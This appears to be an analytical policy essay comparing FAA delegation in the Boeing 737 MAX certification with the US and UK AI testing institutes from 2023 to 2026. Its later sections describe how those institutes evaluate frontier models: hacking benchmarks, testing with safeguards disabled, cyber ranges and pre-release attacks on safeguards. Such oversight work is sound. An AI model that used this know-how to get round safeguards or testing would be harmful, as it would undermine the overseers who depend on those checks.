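### The two accidents

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the plane's next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report didn't mention that they had cut the power. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before it crashed into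 the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then ordered changes to the flight manual, telling pilots how to respond if the stabilizer moved on its own. Officials had named MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the reference. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Another crash in the next few months may have looked unlikely because the estimate covered several decades.

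On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

### How far delegation was to blame

The inquiries agreed on much of what happened but disagreed about delegation. The Transportation Secretary's Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, set up after the second crash, gave the most favorable verdict in January 2020. KCUR's *Report Defends Thorough Work Done Certifying Boeing 737 Max, Suggests Changes* reported that the committee called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and found no evidence that the result would have been different if the FAA had done the delegated work itself. The committee also made 29 recommendations for improvement, on subjects including safety assessments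 and FAA staffing, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*.

The international reviewers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion three months earlier. They believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that made the aircraft safer. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, which the rules had never anticipated. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists who understood this would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, and that work on the paper would have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

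The international reviewers make the better case on this point. They named a specific step that the FAA would probably have taken and explained what it would have found. The special committee reported only that it had found no evidence, and its search was incomplete. MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020) quotes one of the committee's leaders as saying that investigating email traffic was outside its charter. Much of what the public now knows about Boeing's decisions comes from those emails.

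But the international reviewers wrote that with enough FAA involvement, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety." They objected to how the FAA had delegated. The agency at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. It also let Boeing approve about 40 percent of the project's certification plans from the start, and more later, which did not seem to be common practice with other manufacturers.

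The House committee's Democratic staff gave the harshest account, concluding in September 2020 that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and calling the result regulatory capture. Republicans preferred the special committee's account. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that account dispelled the idea of a broken system, according to Ripon Advance. The Inspector General's auditors, who had less of a political stake, put more weight on the FAA's guidance and its failure to fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

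The inquiries are easier to reconcile if three causes are kept apart: delegation itself, information that Boeing withheld, and weak oversight by the FAA.

Delegation removed an independent check by leaving questions about MCAS to people whose employer wanted the aircraft finished on time. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of unit members reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's rules made it hard for unit members to go around their managers. They had to try to solve problems inside the company first, and could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify an accepted method of showing compliance. Even then, they had to send a summary of the conversation to Boeing's delegated organization.

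Withheld information would have been a problem even if the FAA had delegated nothing. Boeing did not update its certification plans to show that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and the ten-second test appeared in at least six internal documents that Boeing had no record of sharing with the FAA. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and, with a unit member's consent, planned to fix it in 2020, but the FAA and the airlines learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. The alert was not essential to safety under FAA rules, but it was part of the approved design, so every MAX should have had a working one.

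The FAA's own oversight was weak in ways that neither delegation nor secrecy explains. Its rules for updated aircraft focused on the parts that had changed and those affected by the changes. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they received little attention, even though MCAS now depended on them. FAA staff involved in the test flights had also learned of the stronger MCAS but did not tell the colleagues who were deciding what pilots needed to know.

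Delegation and withheld information explain much of why the FAA missed the flaw before the Lion Air crash, but they explain less about the Ethiopian crash. By December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS, had its own alarming estimate of the risk and had full legal power to ground the aircraft, yet it chose to let the aircraft keep flying.

### When FAA specialists said no

In several cases FAA staff objected to a Boeing design and their managers overruled them. The House committee describes one such case involving the MAX's rudder cables, which fragments can cut if an engine bursts. In 1989, fragments from an engine on a different type of aircraft cut its hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that it would review how well the controls were protected if a future 737 had new engines. The MAX had new engines and the same vulnerability, and a large group of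 FAA specialists and a safety review panel wanted better protection. Senior managers certified the design anyway. The rudder cable played no part in either MAX crash.

It is clearer who was right about the 787 Dreamliner's batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House committee that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel box because they could catch fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated organization, which decided the box was unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two Dreamliners produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container vented to the outside. FAA managers also overruled specialists on the Dreamliner's protection against lightning.

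Certifying an airliner involves many judgments, and the House committee chose these three disputes because they supported its argument. Managers sometimes have good reason to overrule a cautious engineer. But a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in February 2020 suggests a wider problem. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Of the certification staff who answered, 56 percent thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions.

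Hiring more reviewers would not have solved this, because the specialists had already seen the rudder cable and the batteries and reached a conclusion. Their managers would not let a refusal stand when Boeing objected.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

In January 2020, HeraldNet reported that the House committee's leaders planned a bill to strip Boeing of some or all of its power to approve its own aircraft. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which passed that December, kept delegation but limited it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each unit member, a power it had largely given up in 2009, and companies face fines for interfering with unit members' work. The agency must also check the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical design feature before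 delegating it.

These rules directly address the MCAS failures, but they work only if the FAA enforces them. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG was still unsure whether the agency's oversight could detect future high-risk problems at Boeing. It concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations.

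The old relationship between the FAA and Boeing still showed signs of persisting while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The FAA had appointed independent experts to evaluate the new MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged in the original certification.

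Congress also made a concession to Boeing. The FAA had allowed Boeing to leave a modern system for displaying and ranking cockpit warnings off the MAX, accepting that adding one would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 Act gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying any new airliner without such a system. Two versions of the MAX were still uncertified at the deadline in December 2022, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

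The Act also required an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety culture. Its February 2024 report described a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. The panel also found that, five years after the second crash, managers could still punish unit members through pay and furlough rankings, which help decide who is temporarily laid off.

The FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated authority for only one kind of approval. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for individual new MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the Dreamliner after problems with production quality. The FAA could do this because issuing certificates takes a modest number of inspectors. Even at 38 aircraft a month, the MAX needed fewer than two certificates per working day. Taking back Boeing's design findings would have required far more specialists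 than the FAA had, and the FAA left most of that authority with Boeing.

In September 2025 the FAA returned part of the certificate work to Boeing, and the company and the agency began issuing certificates for both aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line more closely. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, so Boeing keeps that authority until mid-2028 unless the FAA withdraws it early.

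The best-known Boeing failure since the crashes was a production failure, unrelated to MCAS or the certification of the design. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. The approved design was sound, but the aircraft did not match it. Nobody died. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. An Inspector General's audit also found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

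The accident shows that ending delegation does not ensure that defects are caught. When that aircraft left the factory in 2023, the FAA's own inspectors were issuing the certificates for every new MAX, and they did not catch the missing bolts either.

### What happened to the value of the certificate

The FAA was never at risk of abolition. Boeing could not sell an airliner in the United States without its approval, and even the agency's harshest critics in Congress wanted it to do more. Of the two questions about survival and independence, the FAA was secure on the first. Its judgment still failed, which made its certificate worth less.

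Within days of the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, all before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019. Regulators that had largely relied on the FAA's findings then made their own inquiries. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy. In September 2020, officials and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to assess Boeing's new pilot training, Good Morning America reported.

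The FAA let the MAX fly again on November 18, 2020. The new MCAS compared both sensors and activated only once per event, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Europe's regulator finished its own review in January 2021. It also persuaded Boeing to develop an additional source of angle-of-attack data for a later version of the aircraft. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may have contributed to that delay. By contrast, a Malaysian airline had put the MAX into service in 2017, two months after the FAA certified it.

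Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a simulator-training requirement that might have cost it $400 million with Southwest. After a worldwide grounding, it faced the requirement anyway, and foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's certification of Boeing's next aircraft.

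## The US AI testing center, 2023–2026

Unlike the FAA, the US center controls no legal gate, so it has to rely on politics and on the usefulness of its services.

The Commerce Department set up the center inside NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change follows an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

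### What the center does for developers

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first testing agreements with the center in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when a spokesperson said the two older agreements were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements are all voluntary and allow the center's staff to test models before and after release and do research with the developers. By May 2026, the staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

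Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. A private evaluator would find this hard to match. For example, a tester may need secret government information to judge whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon.

The center also assesses Chinese models, and published reports on DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its other duties. Staff help write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and work with companies on voluntary standards. They are also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last duty fits awkwardly with the others, because the people who test American models are also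 expected to defend the companies that make them.

### One test, from access to results

For example, the center tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave the model to only about 40 organizations. The center later published the model's scores for comparison in an appendix to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), a report on a Chinese model.

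First, the developer provides access, often to a version with reduced safeguards. The center's staff used Mythos Preview through a cloud service with its system-level safeguards switched off. These are protections outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The staff wanted to measure the most the model could do, which blocked requests would have hidden. They left the model's trained tendency to refuse in place.

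They then ran several tests on the model. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of possible steps it achieves, from crashing the program to running its own code. The center's CTF-Archive test consists of hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

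| Test (score in percent) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 41.7 |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best of the four at building attacks. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. A developer can run the public tests itself, but PortBench has the advantage that no model can have seen its answers in training. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between two recent Anthropic models at coding, but it scored well below an even older Anthropic model on one of the center's own software tests.

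The appendix gives Anthropic's scores but not what the company did in response. NIST says that its agreements support "voluntary product improvements," and some of these may be too sensitive to describe. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, checked the documents that developers issue with new models for signs of these improvements. Those from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic for its models Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The center may have found flaws that the companies could not publish. But judging by the public record, a developer that lost the center's tests could get much of the same help from the UK institute.

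Developers depend only modestly on the center's tests, however much they value them, because they have such a good substitute. The hardest part to replace is access to secret American expertise, which belongs mostly to other agencies that could offer it without the center.

### A new mission and two directors

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He also made the center industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The administration had dropped "safety" from the name but kept the service to companies, which is close to what the proposal would recommend to an institute facing a hostile government. Testing continued, although Axios had reported that the center would probably shift from safety to speeding up AI.

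In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but he was out after four days. Mitchell reported the department's explanation that officials had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The department gave no reason for its decision, so the two accounts are compatible.

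Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. Many of the field's experts have worked for an AI developer, and Burns seems to have lost the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall announced the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the agreements.

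### The June order and the end of regular publication

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

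The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, while designing the process. But NIST is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about a particular model, and the order doesn't mention the center. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes.

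The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It did not authorize compulsory licensing.

The NSA has expertise in hacking that the center cannot match, so it makes sense to give the agency a large role. The weakness is that one official both helps set the standard and decides, in secret, which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside it can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

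A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the order took effect. Staff could still test models and share results inside the government. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the center could have published its conclusions without the details that might help an attacker.

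The halt was not complete. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the center finished assessing it on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives July 17 as the publication date, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved this assessment individually. They cannot have banned publishing all results for American models, since the assessment includes scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In November, however, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research, and the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the item under "News and Updates" on the center's page.

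### Decisions made elsewhere

The same week as the Journal's report, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails, and Lutnick imposed export controls on the company. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other developers.

The center is part of Lutnick's department and seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the model went offline. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business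 leaders. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Fall held technical meetings.

The same White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and the center again played only a minor role.

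In June 2026, the government created something close to a legal approval requirement for releasing the most advanced models, but the center did not control approvals. A developer worried about its next release had more reason to build good relations with Lutnick and Bessent than to defend the center, a small testing office in NIST.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, took over as acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

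### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the final version with those companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

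Much of what is known comes from people familiar with the meetings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit models nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and the companies' employees would have limited access. A mix of administration officials would run the reviews. In July, Transformer had relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role in the new arrangements. The center may do some of the testing, but no single agency is in charge.

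The companies at the meeting agreed to this. Smaller developers, and those that let anyone download their models, worried that customers would prefer products that looked government-approved. This is close to the protection from competitors that George Stigler described, and the companies most likely to benefit had commented on the draft. The framework may still have been a reasonable response to a security problem, but outsiders can't tell while the text is secret.

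Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had helped organize the 2024 letter supporting the center, objected that the rules would not work if only companies knew them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned."

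In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics quoted in the story feared that politics might shape the center's conclusions, or that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry.

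### Money and staff

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, is spread over two years and brings this year's total to $15 million. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million, which matches the total with the loan.

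The two outlets' comparisons with the UK institute also imply similar budgets for the institute. The Associated Press says the center gets about one-eighth as much, which implies about $80 million for the institute. Transformer says the institute has almost six times as much as the center, which implies a little under $90 million.

| Budget | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| US center, regular appropriation | 10 million |
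| US center, with half of the loan | 15 million |
| US center under the AI Security and Innovation Act | up to 20 million |
| US center under the draft Great American AI Act | 100 million |
| UK institute, implied by the comparisons | 80–90 million |

The regular appropriation is the same as in 2024, when the center had about a dozen staff and agreements with two developers. The center now has agreements with at least five. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the center. The center still has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, but it has lost staff. A specialist who might earn several times as much at a developer has less reason to stay if nobody outside the government will see the work.

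### Who defended it

OpenAI made the most detailed public case for the center by a company. Its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in the same week as the June executive order, would make the center the government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI wanted Congress to give the center permanent legal status, reliable funding and freedom to hire quickly (OpenAI, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*). This put the company at odds with the White House, which had just given the central role to the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

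OpenAI did much more than sign a joint letter. It publicly disagreed with an administration that could delay its products, and asked for more government testing. But the center it supported would assess the most capable models before release without any power to approve or block them, according to a news article reposted on longform.social. Such an agency is attractive to a developer, particularly when the alternative is an NSA process with secret thresholds. The center's lack of power also lets the rest of the government ignore it.

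A week later, the center had orders to stop publishing. By August OpenAI had joined the other companies in accepting a framework that put no one, including the center, in sole charge. OpenAI's campaign had not produced a permanent law or a larger appropriation, or moved the NSA out of the central role, but it may have made officials more reluctant to shrink the center further.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended the center on different grounds. In a June 26 letter, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center keep working and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised its partnerships with developers and emphasized its reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Three weeks later, NIST published the GLM-5.2 report. The letter may have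 helped, but an administration competing with China also had its own reasons to publish the report.

The center had begun to gain the mix of allies that, according to Daniel Carpenter, supported the most autonomous federal agencies. Businesses deciding whether to use a Chinese model, outside researchers, and members of Congress worried about China can all rely on its reports. An order to stop publishing threatens to cut the center off from these allies while leaving its private work for developers and officials intact.

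### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would write the center's current duties into law and commission a study of whether to give the center more authority or move it out of NIST. Supporters wanted to add closer to $100 million, but a House procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under the bill the center could do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale.

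The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, goes further. It would authorize $100 million, close to what Obernolte said the center needed each year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. The draft lost nearly all chance of passing in the current Congress because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept. Trahan also sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework.

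Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. That should help proposals for a civilian agency and make a broad override of state laws less likely. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. He might accept more funding for the center, since the White House requested more for 2027 and Kratsios has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from extra resources. A requirement to publish results, or a limit on the White House's power to direct the center's staff, would probably meet more resistance, though either would do more than funding to prevent a repeat of 2026.

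A founding law alone would have prevented little of what happened. It would have made the center harder to abolish, although the Office of Technology Assessment closed despite having one. Officials could still have replaced the center's director, given the classified work to the NSA and, unless the law required publication, kept the center's reports private.

### How much industry's support mattered

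The simplest explanation for the center's troubles is that developers did not depend on it enough. They valued its tests, but they also had their own testers, private evaluators and the UK institute, and they could release a model without the center's involvement. Only a handful of companies had agreements with the center, so free-riding on one another's lobbying should have been a mild problem. If losing the center's independence would have cost each company tens of millions of dollars, more would probably have joined OpenAI's public campaign. Some may have lobbied privately, but the appropriation stayed at $10 million.

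Industry's support may have prevented the center's abolition, though not its loss of function. The center survived a change of party in the White House, which Lewis had found to be a dangerous time for agencies. The administration gave it a mission centered on serving industry, which suggests that this role helped make it acceptable. But there is little sign that anyone in power seriously tried to close it in 2026, and Transformer wrote in July that it was not under threat, so industry can't take much credit for preventing its closure.

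The danger to the center came from the White House, not from legislators looking for savings as the proposal assumes, and little of it involved the budget. Officials removed a director, restricted publication and moved authority to other agencies, all without a vote in Congress where companies could have lobbied for the center. Developers also had to be careful about opposing an administration that could delay their products.

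But companies did have influence in the White House. Amazon's complaint reached the Treasury secretary, three developers commented on the framework, and business leaders took part in the struggle over Anthropic's models. Companies seem to have used most of that influence on the terms of release, which mattered more to them than who did the testing. Where the threat came from and how little industry depended on the center therefore explain the outcome better together than either does alone.

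The center's most critical public findings have been about Chinese developers, which have no say in its funding. It can still give unwelcome results about American models to their developers and to other officials, but neither group has to act on them or tell anyone. The order to stop publishing reportedly came from security officials, and OpenAI had just asked for a stronger center, so this isn't capture in the usual sense, but the public still loses the information.

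Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought working more closely with the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible. In June, the center's staff had technical knowledge of Anthropic's model, but people outside the center made the decision. If those people now ask for the center's results before they act, the center could have more influence than it had as an obscure part of NIST. But an informal arrangement gives the staff no right to be heard, and the White House can end it if the staff's findings become inconvenient.

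## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

The UK institute has no more legal power than the US center, but it has more money, more staff and steadier government support. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In September 2026 it lost early access to new models from Anthropic and, apparently, OpenAI. According to the proposal, developers will fight for a testing service they value, and this loss of access gave them an opportunity to do so.

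### What developers get from the institute

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's website put its funding at £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which fits the press comparisons with the US center. Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, gave a figure of £80 million in December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She may have been counting newer funding. Even £80 million is a tiny fraction of the more than £2 trillion she estimated the world spends on AI each year.

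The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading researchers into government although it pays less than companies. The institute began as part of a government department and has no founding law of its own, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament.

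Some of what the institute offers comes from its place inside government. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in June, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and other staff came from the national security community. Unlike most private evaluators, they can ask people who deal with real attackers which model abilities would be most dangerous.

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. On a range, a model has to carry out a whole attack, whereas a hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time. The model might start with access to one employee's computer, then have to find passwords, reach other machines and copy a file from a protected server. Testers record how far it gets. A realistic range takes specialists a long time to build, though a large developer could afford one.

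Before a developer releases a model, the institute's staff try to defeat its safeguards and tell the developer what worked. According to a government report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed some of these findings in the documents they issue with new models. Listing them shows customers that skilled outsiders attacked the model and that the developer learned of the weaknesses before the public did.

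In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing models, which is probably its most widely used product. To build a test in Inspect, a tester writes a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model may attempt them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. For a hacking puzzle, the dataset might contain a flawed program and a secret code that the model can reach by exploiting the flaw. The solver would place the model in a sealed-off virtual computer and let it type commands until it found the code or ran out of attempts, and the scorer would check whether the code was correct. Inspect logs every step, so another team can look for mistakes or run the same test on a different model.

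According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, already use Inspect, and it could become the industry standard. Giving Inspect away has earned the institute influence but not much protection, because anyone may copy the code and users therefore depend little on the institute. If the government closed the institute, users would still have the software and could maintain it together, much as members of the CVE program's board proposed to do with the program's list of software flaws.

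The table applies the earlier model of dependence to each service, with D in the last column. The entries are rough judgments for a large American developer.

| Service | Best substitute | What the developer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from people with access to secret intelligence | The US center or the NSA | Little |
| Attacks on safeguards before release | In-house teams and private evaluators | One more set of skilled attackers |
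| Tests on cyber ranges | A range that it builds or rents | The cost of the range |
| Inspect | A copy of the code | Future updates from the institute |
| A public result from a government tester | The US center, which publishes little about American models | Some trust among customers and governments abroad |

The last service is probably the hardest to replace. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, can also vouch for a model, but a foreign bank or health ministry may put more trust in a government with no stake in the company. The British and American bodies are good substitutes for each other in most of the other services, so neither can count on developers to defend it very strongly.

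### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic had let American testing bodies examine the model but not the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had not bypassed the institute with any earlier model. OpenAI was still cooperating with the institute, which tested its Astra model that same week, and OpenAI released the model on September 3.

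In its launch announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. It did not explain there why an allied government's testers could not see the model before the launch. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using its previous Mythos model.

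The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business for the prime minister, told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic." Others in Britain feared that the most advanced models would soon be reviewed only in Washington, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

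On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give these models to the institute until US agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped stop the US center from publishing its reviews in June. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

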